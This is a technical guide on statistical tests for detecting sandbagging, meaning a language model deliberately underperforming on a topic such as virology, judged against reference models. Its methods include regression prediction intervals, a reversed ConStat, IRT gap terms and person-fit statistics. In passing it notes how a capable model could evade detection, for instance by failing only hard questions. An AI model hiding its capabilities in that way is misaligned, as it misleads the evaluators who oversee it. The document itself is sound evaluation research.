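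Dekoninck and colleagues did not require their reference models to resemble the suspect. They even added an imaginary model that guesses at random, to extend the range of scores their curve covered. Distant models can help establish the general relationship between control scores and topic scores, but they are much less useful for judging how far a model of the suspect's strength might deviate from that relationship. A sensible set therefore has most models close to the suspect in strength, some weaker and some stronger, and a few further away. If the suspect is stronger than every other model, the auditor has to extrapolate and should allow for a larger error.

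### Models from the same developer

A suspect model's siblings, the other models from its developer, are attractive references because they often share its training data and methods. Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed all of a model's siblings to test whether they make its scores easier to predict. The effect did not meet their threshold of p below 0.01, with p at 0.011 for percentage errors and 0.094 for errors in points. The first result narrowly missed the threshold, so the test does not prove that siblings are useless. It also measured prediction accuracy over many benchmarks, and siblings may matter more on a single topic whose training data the developer has deliberately changed.

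Models from the same developer can also be misleading references. If the developer removed virology from the training data of all its models, or trained all of them to fail virology questions, the reference models will score low too and make the suspect model's low score look normal.

The auditor can learn more by making two comparisons. The main one should be against models from other developers, and the second against the suspect model's siblings. If the suspect falls short of the outside models but not of its siblings, the cause is probably something the developer did to the whole family. If it falls short of its siblings too, something probably changed in this particular model, and the auditor can ask the developer what was different about its training.

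### Screening the reference models

A reference model with the same shortfall as the suspect makes the suspect's shortfall harder to detect, because it lowers the expected score and increases the residual spread. Suppose the auditor has six similar reference models, an expected score of 72% and a residual spread of 6 points. A score of 55% is then a shortfall of 17 points, or 2.8 times the spread. If two of the six have the same 17-point shortfall, the expected score drops to about 66% and the spread grows to nearly 11 points. The suspect's shortfall is then 11 points, about equal to the spread, and looks unremarkable.

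Dekoninck and colleagues screened their reference models by testing each one in turn, predicting its score from the others' scores. They set the test so that, on average, no more than 5% of the models it flagged should be false positives. When they compared the original benchmarks with newly generated questions of the same kind, three models had suspiciously high scores on at least one benchmark. They removed one of these, Mistral-7b-v0.1, which the test had flagged on two benchmarks. They kept the other two, both Llama models, even though they thought leaked questions had very likely raised those models' scores too. Keeping a reference model with inflated scores makes the test less likely to flag another model wrongly.

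The same choice arises with sandbagging. Keeping a doubtful reference model lowers the risk of falsely accusing the suspect model but makes real sandbagging easier to miss, and removing it does the opposite. If a flagged gap only leads to further testing, missing a hidden dangerous capability is probably the worse error. But an auditor who removes every reference model with a low virology score also removes the evidence of how much ordinary models vary, so the next ordinary model with a low score will look abnormal.

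A low score alone is therefore a poor reason to drop a model. Better reasons come from outside the comparison, such as a failed test run or a developer's statement that it filtered virology out of the training data. If it's unclear whether to drop a model, the auditor can report the gap with and without it. Screening also can't help if most of the reference models share the shortfall, because their scores will agree and the models without it will appear to score unusually high.

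### Testing every model in the same way

The harness, the software that puts the questions to a model and marks the answers, can change a score by as much as the shortfall the auditor is looking for. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, cite Meta's LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7% on MMLU with one harness and 48.8% with another. According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, randomness in a model's answers can move its score by 1 to 3 points between runs, even with identical prompts.

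Comparing against control topics corrects for some of this. If a harness lowers a model's score by 10 points on every subject, its expected virology score falls along with its actual one. The correction fails if the control scores come from a developer's announcement and the virology score from the auditor's own test, because the auditor's harness then affects only the virology score. Published results, such as those Batzner and colleagues have collected for more than 22,000 models, are useful for finding candidate reference models, but the auditor should still rerun the chosen models on both the control topics and virology.

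All the models need the same prompts and access to tools, because a model that can search the web may look up a virology fact that another has to remember. They also need a comparable reasoning budget (the amount of text a model may write before it answers), which an identical limit doesn't guarantee. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues allowed each of their 192 models up to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) per response. On a harder test, a limit like that could cut off a model that reasons at length but not a terse one. If virology questions take more reasoning than the control questions, the model that reasons at length would then show a false shortfall in virology. The auditor should set the limit high enough that few answers reach it, and count the ones that do.

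Evaluators often set a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero to make results easier to repeat. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise. At zero, a model that would otherwise answer a true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time always gets it right, and one that would answer correctly 40% of the time always gets it wrong. This can change the average score and make it depend more on which questions are on the test. Asking each question several times at the model's normal temperature reduces the noise without changing the behaviour being tested.

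The model may also change during the audit. Companies that host models can alter the software or store the parameters less precisely to save money, while keeping the same model name. To test whether models can be recognised by their answers, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues asked 16 hosted models 500 questions for a second time and compared the answers with earlier records. The comparison correctly identified 13 of the 14 distinct models in the group. An auditor can check for changes in a similar way by asking a fixed set of questions at the start and end of testing. Because every model's answers vary somewhat, the auditor first has to measure how often they differ when nothing has changed.

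## Calculating the expected score and testing the gap

Once every model has answered the same questions under the same conditions, the auditor has a control score and a virology score for each reference model. The auditor fits a line to those pairs of scores and uses it to calculate an expected virology score from the suspect model's control score. The auditor then has to judge whether an ordinary model could easily fall as far below the line as the suspect model does, which takes more work.

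### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. An auditor names virology as the disputed topic, then tests twelve reference models and the suspect model on 1,000 control questions and 400 virology questions. The suspect model gets 75% right on the control topics and 55% on virology. In logits, the results are:

| | Control topics (x) | Virology (y) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference models (average) | 0.80 | 0.50 |
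| Suspect model | 1.10 | 0.20 |

The reference models differ a good deal in strength. The squared deviations of their control logits from the mean sum to 3.0, so about two thirds of the models score between 57% and 79% on the controls.

The auditor fits the line by least squares, the standard method, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals. Here its slope is 0.9, so a reference model one logit above average on the controls is typically 0.9 logits above average on virology. The line passes through the two averages, which gives the suspect model an expected virology logit of

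0.5 + 0.9 × (1.1 − 0.8) = 0.77

The expected score of 0.77 logits converts back to 1 / (1 + e^(−0.77)), or 68.4%. The gap is 0.20 − 0.77 = −0.57 logits, or −13.4 percentage points. The difference in differences used earlier is the special case with a slope of 1, and in logits it would give an expected score of 69.0%.

The residual spread around this line is 0.25 logits. To calculate it, the auditor adds up the reference models' squared residuals, divides by 10 and takes the square root. The divisor, called the degrees of freedom, is 10 rather than 12 because the auditor used the same twelve models to estimate the line's height and slope.

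The suspect model's gap needs a slightly larger yardstick than 0.25, because the line itself is uncertain. The prediction standard error is

0.25 × √(1 + 1/12 + (1.1 − 0.8)²/3.0) = 0.25 × √1.113 = 0.264

The 1 under the square root represents the suspect model's own quirks, which would remain even if the auditor knew the line exactly. The 1/12 represents uncertainty about the line's height. The last term represents uncertainty about its slope, and it grows as the suspect model's control score moves away from the reference average.

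Dividing the gap by this standard error gives t = −0.57 / 0.264 = −2.16. The auditor compares that with a t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, a bell curve whose thicker tails allow for the residual spread also being an estimate. An ordinary model would fall at least this far below its expected score about 2.8% of the time. This gives a p-value of 0.028, which is one-sided because the auditor set out to look only for shortfalls.

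The 95% prediction interval extends 2.23 standard errors either side of the expected logit, from 0.18 to 1.36, or from 54.5% to 79.5% as a score. The suspect model's score of 55% is just inside, which agrees with the p-value, since the interval leaves 2.5% of ordinary models below it. A one-sided cutoff of 5% would flag this model, but a cutoff of 2.5% would not. Either is defensible as long as the auditor chose it before seeing the result.

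The p-value of 0.028 is approximate, and much of its apparent strength comes from assuming that ordinary models' residuals follow a bell curve. BenchPress had more large misses than a bell curve would produce, and twelve models are too few to show much about how often large misses happen. A test that used only the ranking of the gaps would not need this assumption, but it would give a p-value of 1/13, or 0.077, even if the suspect model had the worst gap of all thirteen models.

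The calculation also assumes that the suspect model answered as many questions as the reference models did. With 400 virology questions, chance alone would produce a spread of about 0.10 logits, compared with the total spread of 0.25. The two sources of variation combine as squares, so most of the spread comes from real differences between models. If the suspect model had answered only 100 of the questions, the chance error in its score would be about 0.20 logits, which would raise the prediction standard error to about 0.32 and the p-value to about 0.05.

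### The line and the individual model

The shaded band that statistical software often draws around a fitted line is usually a confidence interval for the average virology score of ordinary models with a given control score, not a prediction interval for one of them. Its formula is the prediction formula without the 1:

0.25 × √(1/12 + 0.03) = 0.084

| 95% interval for | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
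| the average of ordinary models scoring 75% on the controls | 64.2% | 72.3% |
| one new ordinary model scoring 75% on the controls | 54.5% | 79.5% |

The interval for one model's score is three times as wide as the interval for the line. The narrower interval shows that the auditor knows the line fairly well, but using it to test a score of 55% would give a t of −6.8 and a p-value below 0.0001. Reporting that p-value would make a borderline result look nearly certain.

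The prediction interval widens as the suspect model's control score moves away from the reference average. If the suspect model scored 90% on the controls, its expected virology score would be 85.3%, but the prediction standard error would rise from 0.264 to 0.33 logits. Even the larger standard error assumes that the line stays straight so far above most of the reference models, which the auditor cannot check with this set.

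### The worst of ten topics

If the auditor had instead calculated the gap on ten topics and picked virology because its gap was the largest, the same score, gap and p-value of 0.028 would be much weaker evidence. The Bonferroni correction, described earlier, multiplies the p-value by ten, giving 0.28. This is slightly too high when the gaps are independent (the exact figure would be 0.25), but the correction remains valid when they are related, as they will be if the auditor uses the same control score for all ten. To get a corrected p-value of 0.05, the suspect model would have to score about 48% on virology instead of 55%.

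A 13-point shortfall is therefore suggestive if the auditor named the topic in advance and unremarkable if it was the worst of ten.

Testing the model again on new virology questions only partly solves this problem. New questions remove the effect of bad luck on the old ones, but in this example most of the spread comes from real differences between models, such as what their developers trained them on. If an ordinary model's weakest topic out of ten is virology, it will probably be weak on the new virology questions too. The auditor should still correct the new result for ten topics, unless there is a separate reason to suspect virology.

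An auditor who is screening many topics or models may find Bonferroni too strict. Dekoninck and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure when they screened their reference models. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own threshold. With ten topics and a 5% limit, the thresholds are 0.005 for the smallest p-value, 0.010 for the next, and so on up to 0.050. The procedure finds the last p-value that is within its threshold, then flags that topic and all those before it. If virology had the smallest p-value, 0.028 would pass only if at least five other topics had p-values not much larger. The procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged topics, so it is useful for deciding where to look next but gives weaker support for an accusation about one topic.

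### Running ConStat in reverse

ConStat, the method that Dekoninck and colleagues built to find scores inflated by leaked test questions, predicts scores without a straight line. It finds the percentile that the model under examination reaches among the reference models on a comparison benchmark, then looks up the score at the same percentile on the benchmark under suspicion:

expected score = F⁻¹(G(score on the comparison benchmark))

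G converts a comparison score into a percentile, and F⁻¹ converts a percentile into a score on the suspected benchmark. If a model has the ninth-lowest control score among the reference models, its expected virology score is the ninth-lowest virology score, whichever model achieved it.

With only 20 reference models, this rule would produce a staircase, so Dekoninck and colleagues smoothed it with a spline, a flexible curve. They chose the curve H that minimises

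Σ(yₖ − H(xₖ))² + λ ∫ H″(x)² dx

Here xₖ and yₖ are the k-th lowest scores on the two benchmarks. The sum measures how far the curve is from those points, and the integral measures how much it bends. A larger λ gives a smoother curve. The researchers set λ by a form of cross-validation, which estimates how well a curve would predict points left out of the fit.

The percentile method treats strong models differently from regression. Regression pulls its predictions towards the average, because a high control score is partly a matter of luck or of strengths that don't carry over to virology. Matching percentiles doesn't do this. For the suspect model in the worked example, the difference is small, with an expected score of about 69.1% instead of 68.4%. For a model with 90% on the controls, the two methods would give about 87.1% and 85.3%, so percentile matching would find a larger shortfall.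 (These figures assume that the control and virology logits have distributions of the same shape.)

ConStat uses the bootstrap to judge whether a difference is significant. It draws new sets of reference models and questions from the original sets, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the difference between observed and expected score. It does this many times to measure how much the difference depends on the particular models and questions. If δ is the original difference, the lower 95% confidence limit is 2δ minus the 95th percentile of the recalculated differences.

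Dekoninck and colleagues tested ConStat on models they had contaminated themselves. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-2-Instruct-7b and Phi-2, on benchmark questions in 70 runs and kept the 61 models whose training ended normally. The training data contained the original questions for 46 of these models and reworded versions for the rest. ConStat detected 89.1% of the 46 when the comparison benchmark was a rewording of the original, and 98.4% of all 61 when it consisted of new questions of the same kind. The one model it missed in the second test had gained only about 5 points from contamination. ConStat's estimates of how much each score had risen were also close to the actual increases (r² = 0.94).

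ConStat tests whether observed − expected is greater than some tolerance. To search for scores that are too low, the auditor instead tests whether expected − observed is greater than the tolerance, with virology as the suspected benchmark and the control topics as the comparison. Alternatively, the auditor can swap the two benchmarks without changing the software. A model that is hiding virology knowledge then appears to have inflated control scores, but the result is in control-topic points rather than virology points.

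The tolerance can't stay at zero in the reversed test. The bootstrap allows for uncertainty about the curve and the scores, but it has no equivalent of the 1 in the regression formula, which allows for ordinary models' quirks. This does little harm when comparing a question with its rewording, because an uncontaminated model should do about equally well on both. The test flagged none of the 20 reference models when it used reworded questions, but it flagged four when it compared different benchmarks, including Phi-2 for a 36-point difference that probably came from the answer format. Comparing virology with the control topics is more like the second case, because they are different subjects. In the worked example, ignoring the models' quirks would reduce the p-value from 0.028 to about 0.001. An auditor can avoid this by calculating each reference model's shortfall from a curve fitted without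 that model, then checking whether the suspect's shortfall stands out from theirs.

A tainted reference model makes either version of the test more conservative, because it raises the expected score in the original test and lowers it in the reversed one. It has the same effect on regression. If one of the twelve reference models in the worked example had an average control score and were hiding 0.57 logits of virology knowledge, the p-value would rise from 0.028 to about 0.07. Leaked virology questions make the reversed test less conservative. If many reference models had been trained on them, the expected score would be too high, and an honest suspect that hadn't been could appear to be underperforming.

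A comparison can miss much of an effect when its two sets of questions are too similar. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, deliberately leaked test questions to four models. The models' accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on rewordings that had not been leaked. Comparing the original questions with rewordings would therefore show only about 6 of the 25 points. Rewording virology questions would be an equally poor control for sandbagging, because a model that withholds correct answers about viruses can do so however the questions are worded.

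Opoku and Banahene also widen their intervals to allow for how far the control questions might differ from the benchmark for innocent reasons. They report the result for a range of allowances to show where the conclusion changes. The worked example fails this test with even a small allowance. Its p-value would rise to 0.05 if the expected score were 2 points too high for this model, perhaps because the virology questions used a format it handles badly.

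### Adding a term for the suspect and the topic

Everything so far has used total scores. Item response theory (IRT) starts from the individual answers. In its simplest form, the one-parameter model, each language model i has an ability θᵢ, each question j has a difficulty dⱼ, and the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − dⱼ)), or equivalently logit(P) = θᵢ − dⱼ

A language model has an even chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability. The formula has no room for a model that is strong in general and weak in virology, because a model with higher ability has a better chance on every question. To test for such a weakness, the auditor adds a term γ (gamma) that applies only when the suspect model answers a virology question:

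logit(P) = θᵢ − dⱼ + γ

If γ is zero, the suspect does as well on virology as its ability predicts. If γ is −0.6, the suspect has about a 35% chance of correctly answering a virology question that other models of the same ability would get right half the time. Such a gap is called differential item functioning (DIF), and test designers look for it when they suspect that a question is unfair to some group of people. They compare people of equal overall ability, so that a group's lower average score doesn't by itself count as unfairness. Here the "group" is just the suspect model. The same analysis can compare languages, and *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that about a third of the MMLU questions tested were relatively easier or harder in another language than in English.

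The auditor can estimate γ by calculating each question's difficulty from the reference models' answers, estimating the suspect's ability from the control questions alone, and then finding the value of γ that best explains the suspect's virology answers. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a similar method for 114 models and 32 subsets of benchmark questions. They kept the questions' parameters fixed and re-estimated each model's ability on each subset, pulling each estimate gently towards the model's overall ability. Reward models, which developers train to grade other models' answers, did better than their own average on tests of judging answers and worse on factual ones. These deviations were typically 0.2 to 0.5, on a scale where models' abilities have a standard deviation of about 1. Nobody had told these models to underperform on facts,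 so training for one purpose can evidently shift a model's results across a whole category.

Analyzing individual answers makes it easy to overstate the evidence, because the standard error of γ measures only luck with the questions. With 400 virology questions, that standard error might be about 0.1, which would put a γ of −0.6 six standard errors below zero. But every ordinary model also has some γ on virology, and in the worked example those values would have a spread of roughly 0.23 logits. The auditor should therefore estimate γ for each reference model too and compare the suspect's γ with theirs. Twelve reference models with 400 answers each provide 4,800 pieces of data about the questions, but only twelve examples of how ordinary models differ.

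Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a term of the same form in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* to find a nuisance effect that an auditor could mistake for weakness in a subject. They analysed 1,348 models' answers to 5,761 reasoning questions and gave each model a separate term for each kind of correct answer, such as "Yes", "No" or option A. Their method, LSIRM, also places models and questions on a map, where a model is more likely to answer nearby questions correctly.

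Some models' results depended heavily on which answer was correct. On a set of 250 yes-or-no puzzles, one model got all 122 questions right when the answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 right when it was "No". Another did the reverse. Two other models' totals differed by only 14 correct answers out of 5,761, but on 2,158 questions exactly one of them was right. If the correct answer is option A more often in the virology questions than in the controls, a model that avoids A will show a shortfall unrelated to its knowledge of virology.

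Balancing the correct answers across letters before testing is safer than estimating these answer-key effects and subtracting them afterwards, and the auditor can still examine the results letter by letter. When Luo and colleagues added terms for such effects to results scored by option letter, the ranking of 17 models moved further from the ranking obtained by scoring the options' text, with the correlation falling from 0.98 to 0.88. Subtracting the effects could also remove evidence of deliberate underperformance. When Cacioli told Llama-3-8B to underperform, it favoured option E, which would itself appear as an answer-key effect.

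### CAISI's ability scale

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses the one-parameter model in its published evaluations. To assess DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, CAISI (2026) placed 35 models on one ability scale using 16 benchmarks from five domains, with equal weight for each domain. It chose the benchmarks before it saw the results. A difference of 200 points on its scale means three times the odds of solving a given task. These are some of the results:

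| | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 999 | 800 | 749 |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software (PortBench) | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 63% | 46% | no result |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 92% | 97% | 90% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro is about 200 points behind Opus 4.6, so the formula gives it a third of Opus's odds of answering a question correctly in any subject. Opus scored 92% in mathematics, which makes DeepSeek's expected score roughly 80%, but DeepSeek scored 97%. A single ability number is a useful summary of these models, but it doesn't show how their performance varies by subject.

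The full table weakens the case that DeepSeek V4 Pro is hiding its hacking skills. An auditor could build that case by using science and mathematics as controls and Opus as the only reference model, since DeepSeek is about level with Opus on the controls and 14 points behind on hacking. But DeepSeek is also 16 points behind Opus on software and 17 behind on abstract puzzles, so the weakness isn't specific to hacking. GPT-5.4 mini, whose overall ability is similar to DeepSeek's, also scored 32% on hacking. All three models score near the top in science and mathematics, so those tests can't separate them well.

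CAISI built its scale to compare overall capability, and an auditor would have to remove the hacking challenges from it before using it to test for hidden hacking skills. DeepSeek's 32% is also partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the challenges and used IRT to estimate the results of the rest. An auditor should leave such estimates out of the test, because they come from the same kind of formula that the auditor wants to check against.

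CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) comes closer to what an auditor needs, with one scale for overall capability and another for hacking alone. GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, was similar to GPT-5.2 overall. On hacking, it was similar to Opus 4.6, which was released two months after GPT-5.2. That suggests a mild strength in hacking rather than a weakness, though the overall scale still includes the hacking tests. The shaded bands around the trend lines in CAISI's charts cover the plausible positions of the line, according to the appendix, so a model outside the band isn't necessarily unusual.

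### Missing the easy questions

A low γ shows that a model did worse on virology than expected, but not which virology questions it missed. Person-fit statistics use that information to test whether the pattern of right and wrong answers makes sense for a test-taker of the estimated ability.

A model might be expected to get four questions right with probabilities of 90%, 70%, 30% and 10%. The probability that it gets the two easy ones right and the two hard ones wrong is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 40%. The probability that it misses the easy ones and gets the hard ones right is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.09%. Both patterns give a score of two out of four, but the second is 441 times less likely.

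The most common person-fit statistic, l_z, takes the logarithm of the pattern's probability, subtracts the value expected at that ability, and divides by the standard deviation. A strongly negative value means an odd pattern. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used it to find the models they had told to be cautious on some or all requests. They set the cutoff at −0.87, the value that 10% of genuine models fell below. The cutoff would have been −1.28 if l_z followed a standard bell curve. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) explains that l_z doesn't follow that curve when the ability is estimated from the same answers, which psychometricians have known since 2001. An auditor should therefore take the cutoff from genuine models, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did. Their detection rates are less precise than they look, since each comes from only about 30 runs.

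They used a two-parameter model, which adds a discrimination value for how sharply each question separates stronger models from weaker ones. These values differed about tenfold within each benchmark, so treating all questions alike, as CAISI does, loses information. But discrimination is hard to estimate. When the researchers fitted the model separately to two halves of their set of models, the 25 most discriminating HarmBench questions in one half kept only 38% of their estimated discrimination in the other. Penalizing extreme values raised this to 76%. An auditor with a dozen reference models has far too few to estimate discrimination and should use the one-parameter model, or take question parameters from a larger published set of results.

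The pattern of answers within virology might also help to separate weakness from deliberate failure. The following invented figures describe a test with equal numbers of easy, medium and hard virology questions:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model answering at its expected ability | 90% | 70% | 40% | 67% |
| Model that is weaker in virology by 0.6 logits | 83% | 56% | 27% | 55% |
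| Model that spoils one in six of its correct answers | 75% | 58% | 33% | 56% |

The last two models have almost the same total score. The weaker model gets more of the hard questions wrong, while the one that spoils its answers at random gets more of the easy ones wrong. With 400 questions in all, the 8-point difference on the easy questions would be about two and a half times the standard error, so an auditor could notice the difference but couldn't rely on it.

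Even a clear excess of easy mistakes could have other explanations. The same pattern would appear if a filter blocked even simple questions about dangerous viruses, or if the developer had removed some basic material from the training data. A capable model could also hide its intent by failing only the hard questions. Land and Bikel faced a similar limit with a reward model that agreed with wrong answer keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. The model might have seen the questions in training by accident, or its developer might have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. They concluded that they could not tell which from the answers alone.

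### When question-level analysis is worth the trouble

For the basic test of one named topic, total scores are usually enough. In the one-parameter IRT model, two language models that get the same number of questions right on the same test always get the same ability estimate, regardless of which questions they got right. So if every model has answered every question, IRT and the regression on logits will usually agree on the size of the gap, and the regression is easier to explain and check.

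IRT is more useful when models have answered different questions. This happens if the auditor combines published results with new tests, or if software failures leave some results missing. IRT accounts for the difficulty of the questions each model received, so it doesn't penalise a model for receiving harder ones.

It is also worth the effort when the auditor doubts the answer key. Land and Bikel used individual answers to find questions that stronger models were more likely to get "wrong". A panel of strong AI models judged that 95% of the 200 questions their method ranked as most suspicious had the wrong answer marked as correct. Removing such questions from the virology set before calculating the gap could prevent the kind of false alarm that MMLU's virology questions can cause.

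An auditor should save every individual answer, even if they plan to use only total scores. The answers take up very little storage, and the auditor can use them to check whether a suspicious gap comes from a few questions, one answer letter or the whole topic. Collecting them later would mean testing all the models again, and some hosted models may have changed by then.

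## How many reference models are enough

The auditor in the worked example had twelve reference models and got a p-value of 0.028. With the same gap and residual spread, an unlimited number of reference models would have lowered the p-value only to 0.011, and five would have raised it to about 0.06. For a single topic and a 5% cutoff, twelve to twenty reference models are enough if they aren't closely related.

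### One patient and a few controls

Neuropsychologists have long had the same problem. A patient with an unusual brain injury may be the only known case, and there is often only a small group of healthy people, or controls, to compare the patient with. Counting how many standard deviations the patient falls below the controls' average exaggerates how abnormal the patient is when there are fewer than 50 controls, according to *A taste for words and sounds*, a case study of a person for whom words and sounds evoke tastes. This method treats the controls' standard deviation as the whole population's, when it is only an estimate.

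Crawford and Howell popularised a remedy in 1998. It is a t-test in which one of the two groups has a single member:

t = (x* − x̄) / (s × √(1 + 1/n)), with n − 1 degrees of freedom

Here x* is the patient's score, x̄ and s are the controls' average and standard deviation, and n is the number of controls. With five controls, a clinician who used the bell-curve cutoff of 1.645 standard deviations would flag about 10% of healthy people, while the t-test keeps the rate at the intended 5%. The regression test in the worked example works the same way but measures the distance from a line instead of an average. It therefore has one fewer degree of freedom and an extra term that accounts for how far the suspect model's control score is from the reference average.

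Researchers also want to know whether a patient is worse at one task than at another, which is closer to the auditor's question. The traditional criteria for a selective deficit required a patient to be impaired on one task and within normal limits on the other. But someone who scores just below the cutoff on the first task and just above it on the second meets those criteria despite performing almost equally on both. In *Evaluation of Criteria for Classical Dissociations in Single-Case Studies*, Crawford and Garthwaite (2005) simulated healthy people and found that the traditional criteria often misclassified them as having a selective deficit. Such errors were rare when the criteria also required the difference between the two scores to be abnormal. For the same reason, an auditor can't establish a specific weakness just by showing that a model's virology score is unusually low and its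 control score is not.

If both scores are on the same scale, the test of the difference is simple:

t = [(y* − ȳ) − (x* − x̄)] / (s_D × √(1 + 1/n))

Here y is the virology score, x is the control score, and s_D is the standard deviation of the reference models' own differences between the two. The numerator is the difference in differences from the first virology table. In the worked example, this test gives t = −2.36 and p = 0.019, compared with p = 0.028 from the regression. The result looks a little stronger mainly because this test assumes a slope of 1 instead of estimating it. Both tests are defensible, but the auditor has to choose one in advance.

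Neither test works well if the scores bunch up at the top. *Single case-control design for the study of the neuropsychological deficits and dissociations* notes that ceiling effects are common on tasks healthy people find easy, and that they considerably raise the risk of false alarms when a patient is compared with 20 or fewer controls. Logits do not fully solve this, because if most reference models get 99% on a topic, one or two extra mistakes can move a model a long way on the logit scale.

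### The smallest shortfall the test can flag

*Disentangling interoception*, a study of stroke patients, describes the modified t-test as suitable for norms from about five controls. That is reasonable for false alarms, but a test that rarely flags healthy people may also miss most impaired ones.

For a suspect model with an average control score, the smallest significant shortfall is the 5% cutoff of the t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, multiplied by √(1 + 1/n). The result is in units of the residual spread. The table also converts this shortfall to points, using the worked example's residual spread of 0.25 logits and expected score of 68.4%. The last column gives the true shortfall that the test would catch 80% of the time.

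| Reference models | Smallest significant shortfall, in residual spreads | In points | True shortfall caught 80% of the time, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.3 | 42.5 | 51.5 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 15.2 | 21.7 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 12.0 | 17.8 |
| 12 | 1.9 | 10.9 | 16.5 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 10.3 | 15.7 |
| 30 | 1.7 | 10.0 | 15.3 |
| Unlimited | 1.64 | 9.5 | 14.6 |

With three reference models, the test would flag the suspect model only if it scored as low as about 26%, roughly what guessing would give on four-option questions. With five, the test can detect only a large shortfall. Going from five to twelve reduces the shortfall needed to flag a model by more than 4 points, but going from twelve to twenty reduces it by less than 1, and adding any number of models beyond twenty would reduce it by less than 1 more point.

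The last column is needed because the test misses many shortfalls as large as its threshold, which is 11 points with twelve reference models. Suppose a model deliberately gives enough wrong answers to lower its virology score by 11 points. Its honest score might have been a little above or below its expected score, like any other model's. If it would have been above, the lowered score still clears the cutoff. This happens in about half of cases, so the test catches a true shortfall of 11 points only about half the time.

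Adding reference models can't remove this uncertainty, because it comes from the suspect model. McIntosh, of the University of Edinburgh, writes that single-case comparisons have "hard upper limits on power", where power is the chance of detecting a real deficit. With 16 controls, a test has a 58% chance of detecting a patient's true deficit of two standard deviations, and an unlimited number of controls would raise that to only 64%. *singcar* (2021), a free software package for comparing one case with a small group, includes power calculators. An auditor can use one before testing any models to check whether the comparison could detect a shortfall of the size they care about.

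An auditor who gets a non-significant result should also report the smallest shortfall the test could reliably detect. With only five reference models, a model could be hiding 15 points of virology knowledge and still show no significant shortfall.

### When a larger set helps

Twelve to twenty reference models are enough only when the significance cutoff is about 5%. An auditor who screens ten topics and corrects for the number of tests needs p below 0.005 for each topic, and the size of the reference set then matters more. At that cutoff, the smallest significant shortfall is 6.4 residual spreads with five reference models, 3.3 with twelve, 2.9 with twenty and 2.6 with an unlimited number. In the worked example, this shortfall would be about 20 points with twelve models and 18 with twenty.

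With more reference models, the auditor can also rely less on the bell curve. If the suspect model has the largest shortfall, the p-value from the ranking alone falls from 0.077 with twelve reference models to 0.05 with nineteen, which is a good reason to use nineteen or twenty if the auditor has the resources. Testing ten topics to the same standard would take 199 reference models, more than an auditor is likely to find at a similar level of capability.

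Once there are a dozen models, reducing the residual spread usually helps more than adding others. If the auditor could cut it from 0.25 to 0.20 logits, the threshold with twelve models would fall from 10.9 points to 8.7, which is better than an unlimited number of models could achieve at the old spread. There are a few ways to attempt this:

- **Better control topics.** In the worked example, the reference models' control and virology scores have a correlation of 0.89. Controls that raised it to 0.93 would be enough to cut the spread to 0.20.
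- **More questions.** With 100 virology questions for every model instead of 400, the threshold would be over 13 points, but even unlimited questions would lower it only to about 10.
- **Closer peers.** Models of similar strength, tested in the same way, may differ less in their quirks. But if they are all equally strong, the auditor can't estimate the slope of the line.

Adding separate control topics to the regression can make the comparison less reliable, because each one uses up a degree of freedom. If an auditor has five reference models and enters law, history and physics as three separate predictors, one degree of freedom is left, the same number as with three models and one combined control score. With so few models, averaging the control topics into one score is better.

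### Related reference models

Everything so far assumes that the reference models' residuals are independent, meaning that one model doing unexpectedly badly on virology doesn't make the others more likely to do so. But real models are often related. Developers train on much of the same public text, so a subject that is scarce on the web may be scarce in all their training data. Many models are built from the same base model, because developers often release several versions of one and other companies fine-tune it further. Some developers also train a model on another model's answers (distillation), which may pass on the other model's weaknesses.

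A list of models can contain many duplicates. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) analysed 1,000 models from a public leaderboard. Only 869 were distinct checkpoints (saved versions of a model's parameters), and all of them came from just 50 combinations of base family and size. Paquin and Jain considered this harmless for estimating question difficulty but warned that it inflates any figure obtained by counting models. An auditor who picked a dozen models from such a list by name could easily end up with only four or five families.

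A standard formula for grouped data shows how much this matters. If each family contributes m models, and the residuals of two models from the same family have a correlation of ρ, then n models fix the average about as precisely as this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Twelve models in three families of four, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family, provide as much information as 12 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 4.8 independent models. With a correlation of 1, they would provide only as much as three, the number of families.

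Related models also make the residual spread look too small. If all the reference models are unusually bad at virology for the same reason, the fitted line moves down with them, and the residuals show only how the models differ from one another. The table shows both effects for twelve models with a true residual spread of 0.25 logits, a correlation of 0.5 within families, and a suspect model from a different family. The last two columns are approximate.

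| Reference models | Effective number | Residual spread the auditor sees | Ordinary models flagged at a 5% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve families of one | 12 | 0.25 | 5% |
| Six families of two | 8 | 0.24 | 6% |
| Three families of four | 4.8 | 0.23 | 8% |
| One family of twelve | 1.8 | 0.18 | 15% |

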